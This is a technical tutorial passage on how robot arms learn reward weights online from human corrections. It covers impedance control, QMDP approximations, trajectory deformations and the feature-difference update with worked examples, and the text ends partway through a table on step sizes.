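# Learning reward weights online from comparisons between planned and human-preferred trajectories

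## The problem: a robot with the wrong reward weights and a person who corrects it

In learning from corrections, a branch of robot learning, a person changes what a robot is doing while it works, for instance by pushing its arm or moving a point on its path, and the robot uses the change to revise its estimate of what the person wants. The methods covered here store that estimate as reward weights, a short list of numbers that set how much each measured property of a motion counts. The robot revises the weights by comparing the path it had planned with the path the person appears to prefer. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) developed this approach for pushes on a robot arm in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, and Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) gave the longer journal account in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment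 Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, extend it to people who move objects near the robot instead of the robot itself.

The running example in both earlier papers is a robot arm that moves a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table. The arm carries the mug high. The person sitting next to it knows the mug would break if it slipped from that height, and pushes the arm down.

The commonest way to control an arm that people may touch is impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985. The arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. In the simplified form that Losey and colleagues ran on their robot, the motors apply the torque

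u_r = K_r(q_r − q) + B_r(q̇_r − q̇),

where q is the current position of the joints, q_r the planned position, the dots mark velocities, K_r is the stiffness of the spring and B_r the damping. (The 2017 paper prints the stiffness term with the opposite sign, which would drive the arm away from its plan.) The arm yields to the push, which makes it safe, and then returns to the plan. It also pulls back for as long as the person holds it away from the plan, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. A learning robot yields in the same way, but it also raises the importance of staying low and replans. The rest of the path drops, and the person can let go.

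### Trajectories, features and reward

The robot's state x consists of the positions and velocities of its joints. A trajectory, ξ, is the sequence of states the robot passes through from start to goal. Features, φ(x), are measured properties of a state, each on a scale from 0 to 1: height above the table, tilt of the cup, distance from the person. Summing each feature over all the states of a trajectory gives the feature totals, Φ(ξ). The reward of a trajectory is then

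R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ),

with one weight in θ for each feature. A positive weight means that more of the feature is better, a negative weight that less is. The person's true weights are θ*, and the robot's current estimate of them is θ̂. A planner, in practice a numerical trajectory optimiser, searches for the trajectory with the highest reward under the estimate:

ξ_r = arg max θ̂ · Φ(ξ).

This is the planned trajectory.

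Suppose there are two features, height and path length, and two routes to the table. The high route has feature totals (6, 2) and the low route has (3, 3). With weights (0, −1), only path length affects the score, so the high route scores −2, the low route scores −3, and the robot takes the high route. With weights (−1, −1), the scores become −8 and −6, and the robot takes the low route. In the first case, the planner correctly found the best path for the weights it was given, but those weights were wrong.

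A correction is any human intervention that changes the planned trajectory. The robot uses it to infer a preferred trajectory, ξ_h, which is its estimate of the whole path the person wants. The next section explains how one brief push can stand for a whole path. Learning weights, rather than just copying the corrected path, lets the robot apply the correction to places where the person never intervened. Losey and colleagues point out that if someone pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will also pass closer to a second table further along. This approach depends on the designer having given the robot the right list of features, which both papers explicitly assume.

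Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. The observed behaviour is usually a set of complete demonstrations by someone who knows the task, often given by taking hold of a passive arm and leading it through the whole motion. The robot computes the reward afterwards, offline, and benefits from it the next time it does the task. Some methods older than the 2017 paper learned from corrections instead of full demonstrations, but they too aimed to improve the next attempt. "Online" here means that θ̂ changes during the current task, while the robot is still carrying the mug. The robot therefore has somewhere between a few milliseconds and a second to compute the change, with a partial nudge as its evidence.

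In shared autonomy, where a person and a robot steer together, robots could already infer online which object the person was reaching for. The only unknown there was the goal position. Reward weights are harder to infer, because the robot has to work out what each candidate set of weights would imply for the whole motion.

### The weights as a hidden part of the state

The standard model of a task like this one is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. If the robot knew θ*, carrying the mug would be an MDP and the person would never need to step in. Because the robot doesn't know θ*, Bajcsy and colleagues make the weights part of the state, so the full state is the pair (x, θ*). The robot can read x from its sensors but has no sensor for θ*, and the only evidence about it is u_h, the torque that the person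 applies. A problem whose state the agent sees only in part is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot holds a belief b(θ), a probability distribution over the weights the person might have.

The reward at each timestep has two parts:

r = θ · φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖².

The effort penalty λ applies to every push, so the best robot is one that nobody has to touch. Pushes are unusual observations because they also move the arm. A planner that took full advantage of this might rely on the person to do some of the carrying. To avoid that, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot treat pushes only as information. In a more general formulation, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person also plans ahead and the problem becomes a two-player game, but neither paper tries to solve it.

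To learn from a push the robot needs an observation model, that is, the probability of each possible push given the weights. The two papers use a noisily rational person:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ) / ∫ exp Q(x, u_r + ũ_h; θ) dũ_h.

Q is the total reward, under the weights θ, from applying the combined torque u_r + u_h in state x and then acting optimally for the rest of the task. The integral runs over every push ũ_h the person could have given and makes the probabilities add up to one. The push with the highest Q is the most likely. A push with a Q one unit lower is about 2.7 times less likely, and a push with a Q three units lower is about 20 times less likely. The formula comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and resembles models that cognitive scientists use for human choice.

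Doubling every weight leaves the planned trajectory unchanged, because only the ratios between weights determine which path the planner chooses. In the observation model, however, doubling the weights also doubles the differences in task reward between pushes, so the model describes a more precise person. The weights therefore represent both what people want and how reliably they act on it.

Given the model, Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each θ by the probability of the observed push under that θ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a robot might consider only two possibilities, that closeness to the table matters or that it does not, and give the first a probability of 0.1. Losey and colleagues used such a two-valued belief in a simulation. If a downward push is five times as likely from someone who wants the mug low, one push raises the probability that closeness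 matters to about 0.36, and a second raises it to about 0.74. Treating pushes as random disturbances amounts to using a flat observation model, in which the probability of a push does not depend on the weights, so the belief never changes.

The model computes Q as if the robot will act optimally from the next step on, which assumes that it will know θ* by then. Someone who has already pushed the same arm four times has reason to expect otherwise, and may push harder or earlier than the formula predicts.

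### What has to go before the robot can compute an answer

A policy for a POMDP gives an action for every belief. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, stress that such a policy does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A robot lost in an office building may take a detour to read a sign if the information will help it enough later. This makes exact solutions attractive but also hard to compute. The exact algorithm in that paper became impractical at around 15 states and 15 possible observations. An arm with seven joints has 14 continuous state variables, not counting the reward weights.

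Solvers have improved a good deal since 2017, which weakens the case for simplifying but does not remove it. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) describes a planner that runs tens of thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor and finds near-optimal policies at least 20 times more efficiently than the previous best parallel solver on large problems. Graphics processors do not suit every search, though. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), on planning for self-driving cars, notes that they lose throughput when parallel searches branch in different directions. These methods are also approximate, and exact solution remains intractable in general. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) still describes high-dimensional continuous actions as a substantial challenge. Seven joint torques together make up an action of that kind.

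Bajcsy and colleagues begin by assuming that the robot will learn θ* at the next timestep. This is the QMDP approximation, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It splits the problem into two that are easier. One is to update the belief after each push. The other is to choose the action with the best average Q,

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ.

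A QMDP robot still hedges between the weights it thinks possible, but it never acts in order to gather information, because it plans as though it were about to learn the true weights anyway. A robot with the exact solution might carry the mug at a medium height early on to see whether the person reacts.

How much this matters depends on how freely people volunteer information. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) used QMDP for a feeding robot that did not know which bite of food its user wanted. The robot turned the fork and moved towards all the bites at once, whereas a method that waited until it was confident of one bite helped for only 31% of the time on average. The earlier *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) defends not gathering information actively on the grounds that the user gives input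 all the time anyway and would probably find questions frustrating. The first reason is weaker for corrections, because a person beside an autonomous arm may push once or not at all, while a joystick user steers continuously. Bajcsy and colleagues expected that robots with longer lists of features would need to gather information actively to tell which feature a push was about.

The next simplification replaces the robot's belief over the weights with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single set of weights with the highest probability given its starting assumptions and the corrections so far. Kaelbling and colleagues had warned against acting on the most probable state alone, because an agent should take into account how unsure it is. Here the simplification affects the choice of path less than it affects learning. Because the reward is linear in the weights, the expected reward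 of a fixed trajectory under a belief equals its reward under the average weights, so an estimate close to that average ranks paths almost as the full belief would. Learning suffers more because a single estimate doesn't show whether it came from one ambiguous push or twenty consistent ones. Later work by Losey and O'Malley restored uncertainty over the weights, as Ngui and colleagues recount.

Even with one estimate, computing Q for continuous states and torques takes too long, so the last simplification replaces policies with trajectories. The robot plans one path from start to goal, and the impedance controller follows it. The robot also treats the push as a sign of a whole preferred trajectory, whose reward is a sum over its states. A single path doesn't specify what to do if the arm leaves it; the controller's spring pulls the arm back. The method also handles preferences about timing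 poorly. Both papers say that learning from a person who wants the same path at a different pace would require another way of inferring ξ_h, or a return to policies.

### The loop

The robot starts with an initial estimate θ̂ and plans ξ_r from it. At every timestep it then does the following.

1. Track: apply the impedance torque that pulls the arm towards ξ_r.
2. Observe: measure the person's push, u_h.
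3. Infer: turn u_h and ξ_r into a preferred trajectory ξ_h.
4. Update: change θ̂ according to the difference between Φ(ξ_h) and Φ(ξ_r).
5. Replan: find the new ξ_r that maximises θ̂ · Φ(ξ).

Without the update in step 4, this is ordinary impedance control. In step 5, Losey and colleagues always replan from the original start, although replanning only from the arm's current position would be faster. If the plan began at the arm's current position, the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance. People can tell from the resistance what the robot currently plans to do and whether they need to push again.

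When nobody pushes the robot, ξ_h equals ξ_r and the weights don't change. In the exact formulation, a push of zero is also an observation, so someone who watches the mug pass over a laptop and does nothing gives evidence about how much they mind it. The loop discards this evidence, along with anything the timing of an intervention might reveal. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tried to recover some of this information from 876 corrections by 120 people. They hypothesised that the robot's behaviour gets worse, as the person sees it, in the time leading up to an intervention. Comparing moments before the intervention worked well for predicting corrections, while comparing the corrected motion with the planned motion was particularly effective for inferring the person's goal.

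## Turning a correction into a preferred trajectory

A push gives the robot one torque per joint at a single instant, and step 3 of the loop has to turn it into a whole preferred trajectory. Losey and O'Malley had already devised a way to extend a push along a path in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), where the aim was to let people reshape a robot's future motion without guiding it all the way. Bajcsy and colleagues took over the formula to compute ξ_h:

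ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h.

### Spreading a push along the path

U_h is a list with one entry for each waypoint of the planned trajectory. The entry for the present moment is the measured push, u_h, and every other entry is zero. The positive number μ sets how far the path moves for a given push. The symmetric matrix A has one row and one column per waypoint and determines the shape of the bend.

If δ contains each waypoint's displacement from the plan, then δᵀAδ measures the size of the whole deformation, and the choice of A determines which deformations count as small. A must be positive definite, meaning that δᵀAδ is positive for every nonzero δ. Among all deformations that move the pushed waypoint by a given distance, the formula gives the one with the smallest δᵀAδ.

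Suppose that a path has fixed ends and three free waypoints between them, and that A is the second-difference matrix, with rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). Multiplying out gives

δᵀAδ = δ₁² + (δ₂ − δ₁)² + (δ₃ − δ₂)² + δ₃²,

so a deformation is small when neighbouring waypoints move by similar amounts. A unit push on the middle waypoint moves the three by (0.5, 1, 0.5)μ, like an elastic band pinned at both ends. If A is the identity matrix, the three move by (0, 1, 0)μ. The middle waypoint jumps to its new place and its neighbours stay where they were.

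The second-difference matrix gives a simple velocity norm, because the differences between successive waypoints are velocities. It leaves a corner at the pushed waypoint. An acceleration norm penalises changes in velocity, which rounds the corner. Squaring the second-difference matrix gives one such norm, and the same push then moves the waypoints by (1, 1.5, 1)μ. Bajcsy and colleagues report using an acceleration norm in their experiments and leave learning which norm to use to future work. Losey and colleagues report using a velocity norm.

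The choice matters because it changes the feature difference ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). In the best-known update, the robot adds a multiple of ΔΦ to its weights. For example, suppose the waypoints are heights of the mug on a level path, and the robot has two features, height and squared vertical speed. Someone pushes the mug down in the middle, and μ is set each time so that the middle waypoint drops by 0.4.

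| Matrix A | Drop at the three waypoints | Change in height total | Change in squared-speed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0, 0.4, 0 | −0.40 | +0.32 |
| Second difference (velocity) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.80 | +0.16 |
| Its square (acceleration) | 0.27, 0.4, 0.27 | −0.93 | +0.18 |

With the identity matrix, the robot learns that the person wants the mug lower and, almost as strongly, that they like abrupt vertical movement. With either of the other two matrices, it learns the preference about height about five times as strongly as the one about speed. Coupling the waypoints makes a large difference in this small example, while the switch from acceleration to velocity between the two papers makes little.

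Coupling can also change the weight on a feature that was absent where the person pushed. If a laptop lies under the first free waypoint but not at the point of the push, the second-difference matrix still brings the mug 0.2 closer to the laptop, and the robot raises the weight on being close to laptops. With the identity matrix, the laptop feature would not have changed.

How much the robot learns from a push depends on where along the path the push comes. With 99 free waypoints and the second-difference matrix, a unit push at the midpoint moves the pushed waypoint by 25μ and all the waypoints by a total of 1,250μ. The same push nine-tenths of the way along gives 9μ and 450μ. The later push therefore changes the height weight by little more than a third as much, because it is close to the fixed end of the path. These figures also grow with the number of waypoints, so a designer who plans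 in finer time steps has to retune μ.

On a real robot arm, the waypoints are joint angles. The correction changes these angles smoothly along the trajectory, but a smooth change in the shoulder angle can still tilt the cup. This is one way a correction can change features by accident.

### Choosing, moving and guiding

People can also supply more of ξ_h themselves. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) gave users three ways to do this on two robots with seven-jointed arms, a PR2 for household chores and a Baxter for a grocery checkout. In coactive learning, the robot proposes a trajectory and the person returns a somewhat better one, which need not be the best. Users watched each proposal in a simulator before responding, so they were correcting a plan rather than a moving arm.

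In one method, the user re-ranked a list of paths. The planner sampled a varied set, sorted them by their score under the current weights and showed the top few on a touch screen. The user watched them in order and clicked on the first that was better than the one at the top. For a carton of eggs, that meant a path that kept the carton upright and close to the table. The clicked path becomes ξ_h without any deformation, and the user has seen all of it. The drawback is that the user has nothing to click if every path on the list is bad but the robot has sorted them correctly.

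In that case, users could correct a waypoint. Holding Baxter's wrist puts the arm in a mode where the motors cancel gravity, so the user can easily move it into a new configuration. The PR2 had no such mode, so its users dragged a marker on a three-dimensional display. Either way, ξ_h is ξ_r with one waypoint replaced, which is the identity-matrix case from the table. Bajcsy and colleagues name this as a difference between coactive learning and their own method. The features in Jain and colleagues' system reduce the problem somewhat, because several are minima or maxima over a third of the path, so lowering one waypoint can change a minimum height just as much as lowering a whole stretch.

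Five people trained Baxter and two trained the PR2 on ten tasks each, continuing until they were satisfied with the top-ranked path. Baxter users averaged about three re-rankings, two guided corrections and 5.5 minutes per task, with individual users' average times ranging from 4.6 to 7.8 minutes. Jain and colleagues conjecture from the counts that re-ranking is easier than guiding the arm. Users could also have re-ranked more often because each re-ranking gave the robot less information. Guided corrections became more common on harder tasks, where users needed to fix a particular waypoint. Users also found it harder to move waypoints on the display than to move the real arm, and both PR2 users already knew the display software.

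### The moment of intervention

None of these methods uses the time at which the person stepped in. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether that time helps a robot infer the person's goal. This matters for deformations because the formula above fixes both ends of the path, so if someone pulls the arm towards a different goal, the deformed path still ends at the old one.

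The data came from 120 people, who each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a shaped block into a hole of the matching colour. The arm followed preset motions, some aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that successful trials would earn them a bonus. The study yielded 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, and the analysis used the first correction in each trial.

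Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the robot's motion and an assumed goal, how likely a person was to have intervened by each moment. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal, so a goal becomes more probable if someone with that goal would have been likely to intervene when the person did. A second model used only where the person grasped the gripper and the direction and speed of their first movement. A third combined the first two. Each model assigned probabilities to possible goals on a 40-by-60-centimetre grid with points one centimetre apart. Wang and colleagues measured how far each model's distribution was from the true distribution of goals that would let the block drop in.

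For corrections that began within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned motion, the combined model was more accurate than the other two. When corrections from the last tenth were included, it did worse than the model without timing. Many participants waited until the end, when the gripper was already near the right hole and its position revealed the goal. Timing also didn't help once the robot could see where the person let go. It therefore helps only at the start of a fairly early correction, but that is when knowing the goal is most useful for online learning. The balance between timing and position in the combined model came from five trial runs on the 80% group, so its advantage there may be partly due to tuning. The model has not yet been tested on a robot that replans in real time.

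The same experiments also provide evidence about the observation model's assumption that people are noisily rational. A network given seven measures of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one given only a measure of path efficiency, which stood in for the usual model. People seem to react both to the quality of the robot's path and to whether it is moving in the direction they expect.

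### Editing the scene

In Ngui and colleagues' environment edits, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture, so any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. If the person moves the laptop instead, the path length, posture and speed stay the same. The comparison is then between the same trajectory in two scenes, so only features that involve the moved object can differ.

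Their method, FERRET, learns new features from sequences of such edits or robot movements that run from where a feature is strong to where it is weak. They tested it on three preferences, using sequences they generated themselves and five random seeds for each amount of data. When the robot only had to avoid a laptop, robot movements were enough for every model, although one needed more data than the rest. Edits had an advantage when a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. No model trained on robot movements distinguished between the two objects, and all of them penalized the whole area. A model that received each object's position relative to the gripper learned nearly the right feature from edits that moved the laptop away. Two networks that were more flexible penalized too wide an area, and an earlier method, whose inputs described the scene less fully, did not link the penalty to the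 laptop.

In the third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The networks learned this from robot movements with open and closed cups, so the result supports giving the learner information about objects but provides little evidence about edits. Ngui and colleagues ran no user study, and it is not yet known whether people would choose to move the laptop when they could push the arm. The method also learns features rather than their weights. The researchers plan to recover weights in later work from edits that make a motion only just acceptable.

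### Is the preferred trajectory better?

Any method that learns from the difference between ξ_h and ξ_r assumes that ξ_h is better under the person's true weights:

θ* · ΔΦ > 0.

For an edited scene, the equivalent is that the same motion scores higher after the edit. Losey and colleagues assume that every correction improves the score. Jain and colleagues require improvement only on average, with an allowance for corrections that fall short, which leaves room for clumsy or mistaken ones. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that people do sometimes correct a robot unnecessarily when it appears more competent.

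A person who chooses ξ_h from a ranked list has looked at it, but after a push, the robot constructs ξ_h and the person never sees it. The assumption that the person prefers ξ_h can therefore fail even when the push was sensible.

Consider a planned path with one waypoint inside a box. The features are the number of waypoints that touch an object and the length of the path, and the true weights are (−3, −1). The person pushes the arm away from the box. If the deformed path clears the box and is one unit longer, ΔΦ is (−1, +1) and the true reward rises by 2. The person therefore prefers the deformed path, as assumed, but the robot also raises the weight on length because it treats the detour as something the person wanted, when they only tolerated it.

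Now suppose μ is too small, so the deformed path is half a unit longer and still touches the box. Then ΔΦ is (0, +0.5), and ξ_h is worse than the plan by 0.5. The person kept the robot off the box, but the robot learned only that longer paths are good. A feature that varied continuously with closeness, instead of counting contacts, would credit the partial move. It would not help with the opposite error, where the bend clears the box but carries a neighbouring waypoint into a vase. The number of contacts is then unchanged, the path is longer, and ξ_h is again worse. The deformation formula does not account for obstacles, so it cannot rule this out.

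Preferences about speed cause a more basic failure. Suppose the arm moves along a straight line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at successive time steps, and the person holds it back at the middle because they want it to go more slowly. With the second-difference matrix and μ = 0.4, the new positions are 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.8 and 4. The arm is slower in the first half and faster in the second, because it still has to reach the same end at the same time. Total speed is unchanged, so a feature that sums speed gives ΔΦ = 0. A feature that sums squared speed rises from 4 to 4.16, so the robot infers that the person likes fast motion. Pushing the arm forward equally hard to speed it up also gives 4.16, so the robot cannot distinguish the two requests. If the person wants the arm to slow down, pushing harder strengthens the wrong inference.

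A method that can represent timing removes this obstacle, but people may still struggle to convey what they want. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, adjusted the trajectory's parameters directly instead of learning reward weights. They treated each push as a combined response to errors in the arm's position and velocity. Twelve people used the method on a three-jointed wrist robot, with the correct trajectory displayed on a screen. When the path was wrong, the method outperformed both a controller that changed the path locally and one that yielded to the person's pushes without learning.

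In a third task, the robot followed the right path with the wrong timing. The method had a lower cost than local bending, but neither its cost nor the time people spent pushing differed significantly from those of the controller that learned nothing. One participant said that changing the robot's speed was difficult and changing its trajectory "much easier". The task was a demanding test because participants had to match both the frequency and the phase of a particular oscillation, and they ended up alternately speeding the robot up and slowing it down. Losey and O'Malley did not test the simpler case in which someone just wants the mug carried more slowly.

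## Deriving the update from Bayes' rule

Once the robot has a preferred trajectory ξ_h, it has to work out which weights θ would lead a person to prefer it. Bajcsy and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of ξ_h given each possible θ and a prior probability for θ.

For the first, they carry the noisily rational person over from pushes to whole paths:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).

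A person is more likely to want a path that scores well under their weights, and less likely to want one far from the plan, because they would have to push harder to get it. Distance can stand in for effort because the deformation formula makes every displacement proportional to the push. Doubling the force moves each waypoint twice as far, so squared force and squared distance both grow fourfold. The match is only approximate because distance also depends on which waypoint the person pushes. On the three-waypoint path with the second-difference matrix, a unit push on the middle waypoint produces a squared distance of 1.5μ², while the same push on the first waypoint produces 0.875μ². The model therefore assigns less effort to the same push near the ends of the path.

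### The integral over all trajectories

As in the model of pushes, the full formula has a divisor, called the normaliser:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ.

The normaliser Z is now an integral over trajectories instead of pushes. It is the same for all ξ_h but varies with θ, so the robot can't ignore it when comparing values of θ. The subtraction of Φ(ξ_r) in the final rule comes entirely from Z. Without Z, the rest of the derivation would give an update that adds αΦ(ξ_h) to the weights. Since features lie between 0 and 1, no weight would ever fall, and the weights would rise even when the person left the plan alone.

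The robot cannot compute Z exactly during a task. A path with 100 waypoints for a seven-jointed arm has 700 numbers, so the integral has 700 dimensions. Features such as distance from a laptop are complicated functions of the joint angles, so there is no general formula for the integral. The robot would also have to recompute it for each θ it considered, and it has at most about a second.

Both papers turn to Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic and so turns the integrand into a Gaussian bell curve, whose integral is known. Call the exponent E(ξ) and write δ for ξ − ξ_r. The second-order Taylor expansion about the planned trajectory is

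E(ξ) ≈ E(ξ_r) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g contains the slopes of E at ξ_r and H its curvatures. In one dimension, with zero slope and a curvature of −c, the integral of exp(E) comes to exp(E(ξ_r)) × √(2π/c). The first factor is the height of the bell and the second depends on its width. At ξ_r the effort penalty is zero, so the height is simply exp(θ · Φ(ξ_r)).

The published approximation keeps the height and leaves out everything else, including the width and the effect of any slope, which the next section examines. With Z(θ) ≈ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_r)), division gives

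P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − θ · Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) = exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).

One extra evaluation of the features, on a path the robot has already planned, replaces the 700-dimensional integral. Later work often starts from this expression. For example, *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which combines corrections with what the person says, takes it directly as the likelihood.

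### The prior and the maximum

Before any correction, the robot has an initial estimate θ̂⁰. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the true weights as a draw from a Gaussian centred there:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α).

Here α is the variance of each weight. The larger α is, the less the designer trusts the initial weights to be close to correct. The prior treats all weights as equally uncertain and unrelated to one another.

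The robot usually sees several corrections, one at each timestep τ when someone is pushing. Both papers assume that these are independent given θ, so their probabilities multiply. This is a strong assumption, because if a robot samples forces 100 times a second, a half-second shove counts as 50 separate pieces of evidence, although the person made only one decision. Losey and colleagues cite Li and others (2021), who extend the approach to corrections that depend on one another.

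Multiplying the likelihoods by the prior and taking logarithms gives the log-posterior:

log P(θ | corrections) = θ · Σ ΔΦ^τ − λ Σ ‖ξ_h^τ − ξ_r^τ‖² − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α + constant.

The MAP estimate is the θ that makes this as large as possible. The middle term contains no θ, so it adds the same amount to every candidate and has no effect on which one wins. That is why the effort penalty disappears from the rule. Setting the gradient of the remaining terms to zero gives

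Σ ΔΦ^τ − (θ − θ̂⁰)/α = 0,

and therefore

θ̂ = θ̂⁰ + α Σ ΔΦ^τ.

The log-posterior curves downwards in every direction, so this is its only maximum. All of that curvature comes from the prior. Without the prior, the objective would be linear in the weights, and the best weights would be infinitely large.

The robot doesn't need to store old corrections, because the sum up to one step is the sum up to the previous step plus one more term:

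θ̂^{t+1} = θ̂^t + αΔΦ^t.

This feature-difference update raises the weight on a feature if the preferred trajectory has more of it than the plan, and lowers the weight if it has less. Bajcsy and colleagues note that maximum margin planning and coactive learning lead to closely related rules from different starting points.

### One number, two roles

The variance α in the prior becomes the step size in the update. New evidence moves the estimate away from θ̂⁰, and the prior limits how far it moves. A larger variance weakens that limit. With ΔΦ = 1, the evidence term rises by 1 for each unit of θ. The prior penalty becomes equally steep at a distance of α from θ̂⁰, so the estimate stops there.

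The step size stays at α after every correction because the approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ. Adding a linear term to the logarithm of a Gaussian moves its centre without changing its variance, so each posterior still has variance α when it becomes the prior for the next correction. The steps would shrink if a robot instead measured a length repeatedly with an instrument whose error variance equalled the variance of the robot's prior. The first reading would move its estimate halfway to the reading, the second a third of the way and the third a quarter, because each reading would reduce the variance of the estimate.

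Abi Nader and colleagues' method also uses utterances as evidence. It treats an utterance as a noisy Gaussian reading of how far the weights should move, which adds curvature. If the prior and the reading both have a variance of 0.5, the multiplier on ΔΦ drops from 0.5 to 0.25 because the robot now weighs the physical correction against a second source. The method then centres a new prior on the updated estimate before the next correction.

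A single α also makes the rule sensitive to units. If a designer switches one feature from metres to centimetres, the feature difference and the change in the weight both become 100 times larger. The weight then multiplies a feature that is also 100 times larger, so the correction changes a path's reward by 10,000 times as much as before. This is one reason to normalise the features, as both papers do.

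Alternatively, the designer can give each weight its own variance. Abi Nader and colleagues write the rule with a prior covariance matrix Σ_prior in place of α:

θ̂^{t+1} = θ̂^t + Σ_prior ΔΦ.

The diagonal entries of this matrix set how freely each weight can change. *QuickLAP* uses a language model to pick out the relevant features from what the person said, and gives the weights on the other features a variance close to zero. Abi Nader and colleagues tested this change to the prior without also using the language to suggest new weights. In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, it cut the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.30, on a measure that compares only their relative sizes. With a simulated arm moving round a block, the error barely changed, from 0.102 to 0.100, so knowing which weights to change evidently isn't always enough.

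### Online gradient descent

Both papers describe the update as online gradient descent and cite Bottou, in *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations*, for the general method. A loss function Q(z, w) measures how badly a system with parameters w does on an event z. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which it rises fastest, so the system takes a small step the opposite way. In the batch version, each step uses the average gradient over an entire training set. The online version uses one event at a time:

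w_{t+1} = w_t − γ_t ∇Q(z_t, w_t),

where γ_t is the learning rate. Single events give noisy directions, and the method relies on the noise averaging out over many steps. In return, it needs no stored data and can learn from events as they happen. Bottou's example is an autopilot that keeps learning how its commands affect the aircraft while the weather and the weight of fuel change.

For the robot, an event is a pair of trajectories, ξ_r and ξ_h, and the parameters θ are the reward weights. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correction, −θ · ΔΦ + λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖². With the two trajectories held fixed, its gradient with respect to θ is −ΔΦ, so a gradient descent step with learning rate α adds αΔΦ to the weights. The prior has no separate term in this calculation, but it is reflected in the choice of starting point and learning rate.

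In online learning theory, the summed form of the rule is called "follow the regularised leader". At each step, the algorithm picks the point that maximises the total of all past rewards minus a penalty for extreme choices. *Computing Optimal Regularizers for Online Linear Optimization* (2024) gives online gradient descent as the case with a quadratic penalty. The log-posterior above has this form, with the logarithm of the Gaussian prior as the penalty.

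Despite the name, Bottou's convergence results don't apply to this update, because they assume that events are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the learning rate shrinks over time. Here, each correction depends on the robot's plan, and the plan depends on the current weights, so every update changes what the robot will see next. The learning rate α also stays constant. A closer fit is the setting introduced in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, where the learner must choose a point before seeing the cost function for that step. The robot likewise commits to a plan before anyone has touched it.

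### A scalar example

The effect of this feedback between weights and plans is easiest to see with a single unknown weight. Let h be the distance by which the robot lowers its path. The reward is

θh − h²/2,

where the first term is the value of being lower and the second is a growing cost of reaching down. The robot knows the second term and has to learn θ. The reward is highest where θ − h = 0, so the robot plans h_r = θ̂.

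The person's true weight is θ* = 2, while the robot starts at θ̂⁰ = 0 and doesn't lower the path at all. Take λ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, and assume an ideal person who always gives the most probable correction. That person chooses h to maximise

2h − h²/2 − 0.5(h − h_r)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives h = (2 + h_r)/2, which is halfway between the plan and the ideal. The person stops there because further improvement isn't worth the effort.

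The first correction moves h from 0 to 1. The feature difference is 1, and the estimate rises by half of that, to 0.5. The robot replans at 0.5, the person moves it to 1.25, and the estimate rises by half of 0.75 to reach 0.875. The next two estimates are 1.156 and 1.367. In general, the feature difference is half the remaining error, so

2 − θ̂^{t+1} = (1 − α/2)(2 − θ̂^t).

With α = 0.5, each correction leaves three-quarters of the error, so getting within 5% of the true weight takes 11 corrections. With α = 0.1, it would take 59.

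The effort penalty dropped out of the update, but it still affects learning because it changes the size of the person's corrections. For a general λ, the multiplier is 1 − α/(1 + 2λ). Someone who finds pushing more difficult, with λ = 2, makes smaller corrections, and after four of them the estimate has reached only 0.69. The robot cannot distinguish reluctance to push from mild interest in the outcome, because both produce a small ΔΦ.

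Larger step sizes make learning faster at first and then unstable:

| Step size α | Error multiplier | First four estimates of θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.875, 1.156, 1.367 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
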